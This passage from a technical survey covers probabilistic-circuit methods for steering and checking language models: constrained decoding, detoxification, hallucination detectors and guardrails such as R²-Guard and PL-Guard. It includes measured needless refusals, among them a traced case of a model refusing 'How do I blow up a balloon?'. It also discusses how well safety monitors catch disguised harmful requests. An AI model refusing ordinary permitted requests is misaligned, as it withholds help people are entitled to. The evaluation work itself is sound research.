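With no words left, B₀ is 1 for both states. For one word, B₁(calm) = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.971 and B₁(heated) = 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.857. Each further row of the table uses the row above it:

| Words left | From calm | From heated |
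|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.971 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 0.934 | 0.768 |
| 3 | 0.893 | 0.708 |

A forward pass over the text so far gives the probability of each current state. If the state is heated with probability 0.25, the probability of no insult is 0.75 × 0.893 + 0.25 × 0.708 = 0.847, so the risk of an insult is 0.153. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows more than 100 trillion three-word continuations, and the recursion accounts for all of them with about a dozen multiplications.

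The table doesn't depend on the text so far, so a computer can fill it in once and reuse it at every step of every reply.

### Steering with keywords and automata

GeLaTo uses these probabilities to reweight the language model's choice of the next token:

P(next token | x, α) ∝ P_LM(next token | x) × P_HMM(α | x, next token)

Suppose the language model gives "ridiculous" a probability of 0.6 and "fine" a probability of 0.4. After "ridiculous", the two-state chain is heated with probability 0.8, and the chance of no insult in the next three words is 0.745. After "fine", these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.875. Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of no insult, then rescaling so the results sum to 1, lowers "ridiculous" to 0.56 and raises "fine" to 0.44.

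For a strict rule, the second factor is zero for any token that makes the rule impossible to satisfy, so the steered model never generates such a token. This guarantee holds no matter how poorly the hidden Markov model fits the language model.

Zhang and colleagues tested GeLaTo with GPT-2 Large on CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for a natural sentence containing three to five given words. With a surrogate of 4,096 hidden states, every sentence contained all the required words. The figure was 88.8% for NADO, a rival method that trains a neural network to predict whether the rule will be satisfied. GeLaTo's sentences were also closer to human-written ones. Improving the surrogate's fit during training brought them closer still, but the guarantee that the required words appear doesn't depend on the fit.

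The original algorithm handled only keywords. Ctrl-G, introduced in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024), handles any rule that a deterministic finite automaton can check. The automaton reads text one token at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. An automaton that requires the phrase "gets cold" needs three states: the phrase hasn't started, the last word was "gets", and the phrase has appeared. The backward recursion then runs over pairs of a hidden state and an automaton state.

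For Ctrl-G, the researchers trained a surrogate with 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters on 5 million samples from TULU2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to continue stories, or fill gaps in them, using required phrases or a set number of words. Human raters scored the results:

| Task and measure | GPT-4 | TULU2-7B with Ctrl-G |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation, rule satisfied | 57% | 100% |
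| Continuation, rule satisfied and good quality | 56% | 92% |
| Insertion, rule satisfied | 36% | 100% |
| Insertion, rule satisfied and good quality | 24% | 79% |

Prompting alone still fails on harder rules, even with a newer model than GPT-4. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) tested 500 such rules, including one that required a keyword to appear on both sides of the word "and". GPT-5.6 Luna satisfied 61% of them when prompted. Ctrl-G satisfied fewer than half within a time limit of 256 seconds, because its automata can grow exponentially with the complexity of the rule. Sun and Meel's method, NFA-LM, satisfied all 500. It uses a more compact kind of automaton and estimates the surrogate's probabilities by sampling, with a proven error bound.

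Rules for code often involve nesting, such as brackets inside brackets, which a finite automaton can't track to unlimited depth. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) presents PASTA-G, which extends the exact recursion to nested grammars by adding a stack that records which brackets are still open.

### Expected attribute probability

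No exact rule defines toxicity, so a classifier has to score the finished text. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) presents TRACE, a method that averages such a score over all the continuations that a hidden Markov model could produce. Weng and colleagues call this average the expected attribute probability. The attribute here is non-toxicity, so a higher value means that toxic text is less likely.

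An arbitrary neural classifier would bring back the exponential sum, because its score for a whole text doesn't break down into parts. TRACE therefore uses a factorised classifier, which gives each token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights:

P(non-toxic | text) = w(token 1) × w(token 2) × … × w(token n)

The backward recursion stays the same, except that the average weight of the next token replaces the probability that the token isn't an insult. In the two-state chain, the earlier calculation in effect gave insults a weight of 0 and every other word a weight of 1. If insults have a weight of 0.3 instead, the average weight is 0.993 in the calm state and 0.86 in the heated one, and the expected attribute probability over three words rises from 0.847 to 0.889.

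This classifier is crude. The word "stupid" lowers the score by the same factor in "you are stupid" and "you are not stupid", and no later word can raise the score. When Weng and colleagues fitted classifiers to scores from Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater, the factorised classifier had a cross-entropy loss of 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural one.

But TRACE is quick to train for a new attribute, because it needs only new token weights and keeps the same surrogate. The researchers adapted GPT-2 Large to imitate 76 characters, such as Abraham Lincoln and Thor, using about 300 question-and-answer pairs and three seconds of training per character. Generating text took only about 10% longer than with the language model alone.

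Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, keep the neural classifier and instead approximate everything near one sampled continuation. Their method, SConE, builds a simple distribution around the sample that treats the tokens as independent and sets each token's probabilities from the rest of the sample. It computes the average embedding (the list of numbers that represents a text) exactly under that distribution, then estimates the classifier's average score with a linear approximation at the sample. Ahmed and colleagues call this "exact inference in an approximate model", which fairly describes TRACE too. Text steered by SConE met its toxicity, sentiment and topic targets more than 95% of the time.

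### Giving the surrogate more context

A hidden Markov model retains little information about earlier text. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the phrase "they fired the coach after just one". The next word could well be "season" or "game", but those are much less likely if "employee" replaces "coach". The paper's standard hidden Markov model, trained to imitate GPT-2 Large, gave almost identical predictions for both versions.

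Learning to Look Ahead uses the embedding that the language model already produces from the text so far when generating text. A small trained layer converts this embedding into probabilities for the surrogate's hidden states, which the hidden Markov model then uses to predict the text that follows. With this change, the surrogate's predictions shift towards "season" and "game" when the fired person is a coach.

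Two design choices keep the method fast. Running the language model again for every candidate token would take about 50,000 runs per step, so the method runs it once and updates the hidden-state probabilities for each candidate with one step of the Markov chain. The chain itself is the same for every text, so the method can still reuse the backward table. Generation took 14% longer than with the language model alone.

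Across different surrogate sizes, the perplexity of continuations fell by about 10–15%, and for the next token it fell by 60%. The improvement is smaller for tokens further ahead, partly because a surrogate with 4,096 hidden states can carry at most 12 bits forward from the earlier text, however good the new layer is.

The new layer also removes some of an ordinary circuit's coherence. It sets new hidden-state probabilities at every step, so the current forecast is not guaranteed to equal the weighted average of the forecasts after each possible next word.

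### The fall in toxicity

Both teams tested their methods on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that language models tend to continue with toxic text. The standard test generates 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and scores their toxicity with Perspective. The first results column in the table is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. The second is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more.

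| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 |
| GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on preferences (DPO) | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.51 |
| TRACE with sharpened scores | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 |
| Learning to Look Ahead | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 |

Yidou-Weng and colleagues report the change from 0.254 to 0.015 as a fall in average toxicity. Their appendix gives these numbers as a probability, and they match the measure the paper defines as the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. The chance that a single continuation is toxic is much lower, and would have fallen from about 1.2% to about 0.06% if all prompts were equally risky.

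The better surrogate accounts for very little of this large reduction, since TRACE had already reached 0.016 with a plain hidden Markov model. Knowing whether the text is about a coach or an employee may matter little for avoiding toxic words. The extra context made more difference on CommonGen, where BLEU, the standard score for similarity to human-written sentences, rose from 0.290 to 0.321.

### Why a rough estimate can steer

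The reweighting formula uses only the ratios between the surrogate's estimates for different candidate tokens. In the example with "ridiculous" and "fine", the estimates were 0.745 and 0.875. Halving both, to 0.3725 and 0.4375, would leave the steered probabilities at 0.56 and 0.44. A surrogate that was wrong by the same factor for every candidate would therefore steer as well as a correct one, even though its estimates could not be relied on as forecasts.

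The language model also limits the damage from uneven errors. It still supplies the next-token probabilities at every step, so it can keep the text fluent even when the surrogate models language poorly. Sun and Meel used surrogates with only 128 hidden states. On a four-point quality scale, text from Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, averaged 2.48 with their method and 1.84 with XGrammar, which blocks forbidden tokens without looking ahead at which tokens make the rule easier to satisfy. In one case XGrammar's output repeated the word "end" 46 times before meeting the rule.

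A more accurate surrogate still helps. When Weng and colleagues trained one for Gemma-2B on 10 million samples instead of 1 million, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 3% to 2%.

But good steering can also require deliberately inaccurate estimates. Before training TRACE's toxicity classifier, the researchers transformed the Perspective scores by multiplying their log-odds by 10 and adding 3. A text with a 0.2 probability of being non-toxic has log-odds of −1.39, which become −10.9, so its training target is about 0.00002. During generation, a setting called the decoding multiplier can sharpen the expected attribute probability again, by an amount the user chooses. As the table shows, this second step reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity. The resulting numbers work well as a penalty on risky tokens, but they are not reliable estimates of the probability that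 a reply will be toxic.

### What a forecast would need

To forecast the unsteered model, the surrogate's continuations must resemble the language model's and the classifier must be right about them. The earlier bound for surrogates carries over, with the classifier's error as the first term. If c is the classifier's score for a text and c* is the true probability that the text has the attribute, then

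|true rate − surrogate's estimate| ≤ average of |c* − c| + TV

The average is over the language model's own continuations, and TV is the total variation distance between its continuations and the surrogate's.

The first term is zero for a strict rule that a program can check. It may be large for toxicity, because TRACE's factorised classifier matched Perspective's scores poorly. Perspective is itself a model, so even a perfect match with its scores would not guarantee agreement with human judgement.

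The second term is hard to bound usefully. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a distance of at most 0.05 only if the KL divergence over the whole continuation is at most 0.005, or about 0.0002 bits per token for 32 tokens. The perplexity gains in Learning to Look Ahead equal 0.15 to 0.23 bits per token, so the plain surrogate's KL divergence from GPT-2 must have been at least that large, which is roughly 700 to 1,000 times the limit.

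A surrogate can match the language model poorly overall and still get a particular forecast right. For example, one that always mixed up "Tuesday" and "Thursday" would have a very low likelihood but could still predict the rate of insults perfectly.

A surrogate could also fail by ignoring differences between prompts. In the coach example, suppose half of all prompts mention a coach and half an employee, and GPT-2's continuation is about sport for 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. A surrogate that forecast the average, 0.55, for every prompt would be calibrated over all the prompts but, like the constant rain forecast, uninformative about any one of them.

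The surrogate also depends on its training samples. Weng and colleagues sampled text without prompts, so their surrogate learned what the language model writes on its own, which may differ from how it answers users. For the toxicity tests, Yidou-Weng and colleagues instead sampled continuations of the benchmark's training prompts. A deployer would need to sample continuations of prompts like those real users send, and to retrain the surrogate whenever the language model changed.

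### The missing comparison

The papers on GeLaTo, Ctrl-G, TRACE, Learning to Look Ahead, NFA-LM and PASTA-G report the surrogate's likelihood, the share of steered outputs that satisfy a rule, and the quality or toxicity of the steered text. None of them compares the surrogate's probability for an event with how often that event happens when the language model runs unsteered.

Two of them check probabilities, but against the surrogate rather than the language model. Sun and Meel computed the exact surrogate probabilities by brute force for 232 of their 500 rules. The largest relative error was about 0.3%, far below the 10% limit they had guaranteed. They state that their guarantees "do not bound this HMM-to-LM approximation". Scribner and colleagues tested PASTA-G on randomly generated two-state Markov models with sequences of up to ten tokens, and its answers matched brute-force sums exactly.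 Both checks test the algorithms, which could pass even if the surrogate did not resemble any language model.

The missing test would be easy to run. For each prompt, a researcher would record the surrogate's forecast, using a classifier trained on unstretched scores, and generate continuations from the unsteered language model, then compute the forecasts' calibration error. The standard toxicity benchmark requires 250,000 continuations from unsteered GPT-2, so researchers who run it already generate most of the data needed.

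## Circuits attached to a neural network's activations and outputs

A circuit that imitates a whole language model has to learn a distribution over texts, which circuits still do poorly. A circuit attached to one part of a network has an easier task. It can model the network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to an output, or combine probabilities that networks have already estimated.

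### Scoring a hidden state

Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations. Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, introduced PCNet, which uses a circuit to flag them. It reads the language model's last hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 in the larger models) from which the model predicts the next token. The pipeline has three steps:

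1. A two-layer neural network compresses the hidden state to 128 numbers.
2. A circuit with about 1,000 nodes gives those numbers a density, and the score is the density's negative logarithm.
3. If the score is above a threshold, PCNet flags the state as a likely hallucination.

Training updates the compressing network and the circuit together, using 250 true and 250 false examples, while the language model stays fixed. Most of the training loss (80%) rewards a high density for true examples. The rest is a contrastive term that adds a penalty unless a true example's log-density is at least 5 higher than a false one's. In one illustration, advice to take antibiotics for a virus scored 7.41, and corrected advice to rest and drink fluids scored −2.31.

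Nielsen and colleagues tested PCNet on four language models and four question-answering benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen false example scores higher than a randomly chosen true one (0.5 for guessing).

| Language model | CoQA | SQuAD v2.0 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
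| Mistral-7B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

The scores in the first three columns are excellent, but some of the test cases look easy. In the TriviaQA examples printed in the paper, the false answer to "Who was Henry VIII's second wife?" is "PARIS", and the false answer to a question asking what people with thalassophobia fear is "Jonathan Swift". These look like correct answers to other questions. TruthfulQA uses common misconceptions, which are closer to the mistakes a good language model would make. PCNet does much worse on it, though it still beats the four rival detectors, none of which scored above 0.61.

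Another common measure, F1, combines the share of flagged cases that are false with the share of false cases that get flagged. If half the cases are false, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67. PCNet's F1 on TruthfulQA ranged from 0.69 to 0.78, so for the smallest model PCNet was barely better than flagging every answer.

Nielsen and colleagues suggest that more capable models separate truth from falsehood more clearly in their hidden states. The TruthfulQA results give this little support, because the model with 8 billion parameters scored lower than the one with 4 billion. The paper doesn't report a transfer test, in which a detector trained on one benchmark is tried on another. Such a test would show whether PCNet has learned something general about falsehood or only how the false examples in each benchmark differ from the true ones.

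### What is exact about the score

Nielsen and colleagues describe the score as an exact negative log-likelihood. The circuit evaluates its function without sampling, but that function differs from the probability that a statement is true.

The density describes the 128 compressed numbers, not the original hidden state. Because the compression is learned, its scale is partly arbitrary. If the compression halved all 128 numbers and an ordinary circuit narrowed its input distributions to match, every density would be multiplied by 2¹²⁸ and every score would fall by about 89, but the detector would flag the same statements.

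The circuit's output can't be read as a probability density either, because it isn't normalized. Each input node has a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies its log-density, which raises the density to a power below 1. A gate of 0.5, for example, turns a standard bell curve, which has an area of 1, into its square root, which has an area of 2.24. If all 128 input nodes were like this, the circuit's "probabilities" would add up to about 10⁴⁵. Nielsen and colleagues call the root's output unnormalized. For a fixed circuit, the total is the same for every statement, so the ranking isn't affected.

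The contrastive term moves the score further from a pure density estimate by pushing false training examples into low-density regions. This makes PCNet partly a classifier trained on labelled data, and a new kind of falsehood may not fall in those regions.

The threshold is the one with the highest F1 on a validation set, so it depends on how common false statements are in that set.

### A ranking is not a probability

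AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is not evidence of calibration, and neither were the earlier tests that ranked images by density. PCNet also sets the strength of its intervention by applying a sigmoid function to the score minus the threshold, so a score 2 above the threshold becomes 0.88. The method does not ensure that 88% of statements with that score are false.

The share of flagged statements that are false also depends on how common false statements are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of false statements and 10% of true ones. Among 1,000 statements of which half are false, it flags 450 false and 50 true ones, so a flagged statement is false 90% of the time. If only 5% of the statements are false, it flags 45 false and 95 true ones, so a flagged statement is false only 32% of the time, even though the AUROC is the same.

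False alarms matter because whenever PCNet flags a state, it triggers a correction, in which the decoder looks ahead at the eight most probable next tokens and penalizes those that would lead to a high score. In the correction tests, half of the original answers were correct. With Llama-3.2-1B, PCNet triggered the correction on 78% of prompts, so it must have flagged at least 56% of the correct answers. PCNet is still useful for deciding when to correct. Correcting every token spoiled 54% of correct answers on average across the models, while correcting only when PCNet flagged a state protected 79% of them.

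Two of the paper's TruthfulQA measures track how strongly the language model prefers true answers to false ones. The paper says they capture calibrated uncertainty, but this preference can grow stronger without the model's probabilities becoming calibrated. The paper doesn't report a calibration error for PCNet.

### Combining concepts with a circuit

Other designs put the circuit after the neural network. The network estimates probabilities for several concepts that people can understand, and the circuit computes what they imply. Researchers call such combinations of neural networks and explicit reasoning neurosymbolic.

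Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, apply this to images. For a traffic sign, the neural network estimates the probabilities of each shape, colour, symbol and text. A circuit, which models how these attributes go with each type of sign, then gives the probability of class y for image x:

P(y | x) = Σ_a P(y | a) × P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x) × … × P(a_K | x)

The sum covers every combination a of attribute values. The formula assumes that the attributes contain everything in the image that matters for the class and that they are independent of one another given the image.

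Under these assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the total error, measured by the average total variation distance from the true class probabilities:

total error ≤ sum of the attribute errors + 2 × circuit error

The circuit error is the distance between the circuit's joint distribution of attributes and classes and the true one. It counts twice because the circuit's estimates can be wrong both for how common a combination of attributes is and for how often that combination occurs with each class.

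The next table applies the bound to the four datasets. The attribute errors come from a simpler model with the same kind of attribute network.

| Dataset | Attributes | Mean error per attribute | Sum of attribute errors | Accuracy of the best version | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two digits | 2 | 0.0058 | 0.012 | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Traffic signs | 4 | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
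| Animals | 4 | 0.0775 | 0.31 | 87.3% | 93.4% |
| Faces | 5 | 0.1759 | 0.88 | 33.7% | 37.0% |

The attribute errors add almost nothing to the bound for traffic signs, but they add 0.88 for faces. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound for faces is nearly useless even before adding the circuit's error. Chen and colleagues report the circuit's average likelihood on test data instead of its error.

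### Guardrails for language models

A guardrail is a separate system that checks a language model's inputs or outputs for unsafe content. Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, start with existing moderation models, which give each text a probability for categories such as self-harm and for being unsafe overall. R²-Guard then combines these probabilities using logical rules such as "self-harm implies unsafe". It gives each possible combination of true and false categories a weight:

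weight = product of the individual probabilities × exp(total weight of the rules it satisfies)

Dividing the total weight of the "unsafe" combinations by the total weight of all combinations gives the final probability.

Suppose the models give self-harm a probability of 0.7 and "unsafe" a probability of 0.48, and the rule has a weight of 2. The rule multiplies the weight of every combination by e², or about 7.4, except self-harm without "unsafe". The weights of the two unsafe combinations add up to 3.55 out of a total of 5.06, so the final probability of "unsafe" is 0.70.

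The time the full calculation takes grows exponentially with the number of categories. Kang and Li's faster version, which they call a probabilistic circuit, sorts the categories into clusters and reasons about one cluster at a time. In their example, the full calculation raises the probability that a text is unsafe from 0.48 to 0.63, while the faster version raises it to 0.65. The faster version is therefore an approximation to the full model, but it gives almost the same results in 6% of the reasoning time.

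Both versions averaged 0.869 across six benchmarks on AUPRC, another measure that depends only on ranking. Taking the highest score from the same moderation models gave 0.816, so the rules help separate safe from unsafe text. R²-Guard also flagged about 99% of harmful requests disguised by several kinds of attack, compared with 75% for the highest-score method. That test used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and contained only harmful requests. A rule such as "self-harm implies unsafe" can only raise the probability of "unsafe", so some of this improvement may come from higher scores on all requests, including safe ones.

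The final probabilities are unlikely to be calibrated. In one training option, Kang and Li set the rule weights using random simulated scores and label a case unsafe whenever any category's score is above 0.5. This step uses no real text or human judgement.

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ProbLog, a programming language for rules with uncertain facts that typically compiles its queries into circuits. The language model Phi-3 first answers the user, then judges 16 statements about the exchange, such as "the response refuses the request". For each statement, PL-Guard takes the probabilities of the next tokens "True" and "False" and rescales them to add up to 1. ProbLog combines the results using a written policy. If any rule for unsafe answers has a probability above 0.5, Phi-3 refuses or rewrites its answer. Otherwise, if a rule for needless refusals has a probability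 above 0.5, Phi-3 answers helpfully.

The test used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. Another language model, from the Qwen family, judged the final answers:

| Method | Safe prompts refused or needlessly limited | Unsafe prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Phi-3 as a judge | 5.2% | 6.0% |
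| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% |

PL-Guard gave one harmful answer and 36 needless refusals, while the judge gave 12 and 13. PL-Guard is the better choice if a harmful answer is much worse than a needless refusal. The evidence is limited, though, because the 16-statement policy tied for best of the four that Chatterji and colleagues tried on the same prompts, and it differed from the simplest policy by three harmful answers.

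Chatterji and colleagues say the True/False scores "are not calibrated". They propose recalibrating them in future work, with separate corrections for high-risk statements.

### Exact answers from wrong or dependent inputs

Better-calibrated inputs would help, but they would not be enough. Consider 1,000 conversations in which a network gives a probability of 0.2 that the request is harmful and 0.3 that the reply contains detailed instructions. A violation requires both, so a circuit that treats the two as independent multiplies them and gets exactly 0.06. The true rate of violations could be very different:

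| What actually happens | Circuit's probability | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs are calibrated and independent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Both are calibrated, and every harmful request gets instructions | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Both are calibrated, and no harmful request gets instructions | 0.06 | 0 |
| Half of the requests are harmful, and the two are independent | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The arithmetic is exact in every row. The inputs are calibrated in the second and third rows too, but the probabilities of two events don't determine how often they happen together.

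In one of PL-Guard's published traces, Phi-3 at first refused to answer the question "How do I blow up a balloon?" The input probabilities were 0.867 for a refusal and 0.621 for a harmless context. ProbLog gave a probability of 0.539 for a needless refusal, which matches the product of the two inputs. Because this was above 0.5, the system correctly recommended answering. But depending on how the two inputs are related, the probability of both could be anything from 0.488 to 0.621, and at the lower end the system would have kept the refusal.

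A circuit can represent dependent concepts, as the two-warnings circuit does, but someone has to supply or learn the dependence. Most neurosymbolic systems leave it out because assuming independence simplifies training and inference.

### The dispute over independence

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, show that the assumption can also make networks overconfident during training. Suppose that a network learns to read traffic lights under the rule that red and green can't both be on. With independent outputs, the probability that the rule holds is

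1 − P(red) × P(green)

Training pushes the probability that the red and green lights aren't both on towards 1, which requires one light's probability of being on to be zero. The network becomes certain that a particular light is off, even without any evidence about which one. It can't represent an even chance of red or green, because giving each light an independent probability of 0.5 would leave a 0.25 chance that both are on. The researchers prove that this bias towards certainty holds for rules in general.

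Faronius and Dos Martires dispute the earlier conclusions in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), attributing them to a non-standard training loss that omits negative examples. In their experiments, the independence assumption helped learning because it prevented the network from settling early on one of several possible answers.

Replying in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) argue that those experiments used an unusually easy problem, in which the labels eventually determine what every concept means. They tested a problem without this property, in which a network sees two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and is trained only on whether they differ. Reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gives the same labels, so the data can't determine which reading is right.

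In 20 training runs with independent outputs, the network always learned to predict the labels, but in 11 runs it swapped the digits. It was highly confident whether or not it had swapped them. A network that represented this ambiguity would give each of the two readings a probability of 0.5. Independent outputs can't do that, because if each digit has a 0.5 chance of being 1, the chance that the digits differ is also 0.5, even when the label is certain.

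The table compares this network with an autoregressive one, which uses the first digit when predicting the second and so can represent dependence between them. The "spread-out" loss rewards the network for giving equal probability to every reading that fits the label.

| Network and loss | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard loss | 99.8% | 45.0% | 0.55 |
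| Autoregressive, standard loss | 99.9% | 45.0% | 0.55 |
| Autoregressive, spread-out loss | 99.9% | 51.0% | 0.10 |

Allowing dependence had no effect without the new loss, but on the easier problem that loss lowered the autoregressive network's concept accuracy from 99.9% to 88.8% and raised its calibration error from about 0.001 to 0.15. Independence works well if the labels determine the concepts. If they don't, a network with independent outputs usually can't represent the correct uncertainty about them.

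### Reasoning shortcuts

Swapping the digits is a reasoning shortcut, in which a system gets the right answers from concepts with the wrong meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) analysed the causes of these shortcuts, using a driving example. If a car must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still makes it stop every time. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that even training on every combination of lights and pedestrians may not help, because the correct and faulty networks agree on all of them. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network with another rule, such as one that lets an emergency vehicle pass red lights.

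Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, measured the effect on calibration. They trained DeepProbLog, a neural extension of ProbLog, to add handwritten digits, using pairs of digits chosen so that only the meaning of 0 was clear from the sums. Their remedy, BEARS, trains several networks in turn. Each must predict the sums correctly but is rewarded for reading the digits differently from the earlier ones, and BEARS averages their concept probabilities. The table gives calibration errors:

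| Method | Sums, familiar pairs | Digits, familiar pairs | Sums, new pairs | Digits, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| With sampled dropout | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| With an ordinary ensemble | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| With BEARS | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

DeepProbLog would have had an almost perfect calibration score if tested only on its final answers for familiar data, even though its confidence in the digits was nearly worthless. On new pairs of digits, its sums were almost always wrong, but it remained confident. Dropout made almost no difference, probably because it slightly varies one solution, while a shortcut is a separate solution that fits the data equally well.

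BEARS roughly halved the concept error, but it required training five to ten networks, and calibration was slightly worse for the familiar sums. On real dashcam images, it lowered the concept error from 0.84 to 0.58, which is still very high. Its uncertainty also helped in deciding what to label. In a task with coloured shapes, labelling the 50 objects with the highest uncertainty raised concept accuracy above 90%, while accuracy levelled off at about 75% when objects were chosen at random.

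Labelling the concepts directly is the most reliable remedy, but it takes a lot of work. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) reduces that work by using a single labelled image of each digit to fix its meaning. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) instead guides training with background knowledge about how concepts relate. Another option is to check the rules themselves for problems. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and examines when the rules allow only one assignment of meanings.

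These shortcuts arise when a network learns its concepts from the final labels alone. PL-Guard avoids this problem by describing each concept to Phi-3 in words, though Phi-3 can still misjudge it. Chen and colleagues train their attribute network on labelled attributes, but then adjust the whole system using only class labels. That stage could in principle shift what the attributes mean, so their calibration is worth measuring again afterwards.

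### How much of the reasoning is visible

Chen and colleagues present their system as interpretable by design. For each prediction, it can report the combination of attributes that contributed most, such as a red circle with a slash for a "no entry" sign. There are so few attributes that it can find this combination by trying every possible one. If the prediction was wrong, the system can also search for changes to the attribute probabilities that would have corrected it.

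PL-Guard's traces are also easy to follow. In another published case, a user asked how to get someone else's official record. Phi-3 gave a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the response contained harmful instructions. ProbLog calculated a 0.006 risk of an unsafe answer, which matches their product, so the system kept the original answer. XSTest labels the prompt unsafe, and the evaluator counted the final answer as a failure. Chatterji and colleagues note that the label is debatable because the answer only directed the user to the right government office.

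The trace helps with debugging because it shows that the logic worked as written and that the low probabilities came from Phi-3. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding statements about other people's records and about whether the user is authorized to see them, which would not require retraining. But the trace doesn't show why Phi-3 gave the request a 0.060 chance of being harmful. Phi-3 may have failed to detect the privacy issue or given it little weight, or the token scores may be a poor measure of its assessment. The trace also doesn't show how Phi-3 produces the new answer, which may not follow the recommendation.

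PCNet reveals less because its circuit has no named concepts. A circuit can show which of its inputs look unusual, and if those inputs are pixels, a person can look at the unusual part of the picture. The inputs to PCNet's circuit are 128 learned numbers, so knowing that the 57th is unusually high would not tell anyone what was wrong with the statement.

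## Guarantees from held-out data and repeated sampling

Exact inference does not measure how closely a circuit matches the world or the network it imitates. Some statistical methods give guarantees without requiring a correct model. They involve running the system many times or checking its predictions against held-out data, which was not used in training.

### Bounding a failure rate

A company wants to know how often its chatbot gives a dangerous answer. It draws n prompts at random from those that users send, runs the chatbot once on each, and finds no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

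(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If 3,000 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the chatbot's failure rate is just under 0.1%. A chatbot that failed more often than that would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once in those runs. One failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

This calculation assumes nothing about how the chatbot works. A surrogate estimates the same kind of probability, but there is no useful bound on how much the surrogate differs from the chatbot. The sampling bound does require independent runs, prompts like those the deployed system will receive, and a reliable way to recognize a failure. If the company updates the chatbot or attracts different users, it has to test again.

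The number of runs needed grows quickly as failures become rarer. Setting an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate takes about 3 million runs without a failure. Measuring a rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 100 failures, and so about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed by oversampling the cases most likely to fail and then reweighting the results. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 asks about explosives, and the chatbot fails on 10% of those and on no others, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. If half of 1,000 test prompts are about explosives, about 50 will fail. Each failure is given a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs to produce as many failures.

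But this only works if the tester knows where to look for failures. The other 500 prompts produce no failures, which only bounds the failure rate on ordinary prompts at about 0.6%. The estimate of one in 100,000 is accurate in this example, but the test doesn't rule out a much higher rate.

### A risk estimate for each reply

A single failure rate doesn't tell an operator which replies to stop. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, used repeated sampling to train a model that estimates the risk of each reply after its first few tokens. They built the training data in three steps:

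1. A language model writes the first 5 to 15 tokens of a reply.
2. It then continues from that point 16 separate times, for up to 512 tokens.
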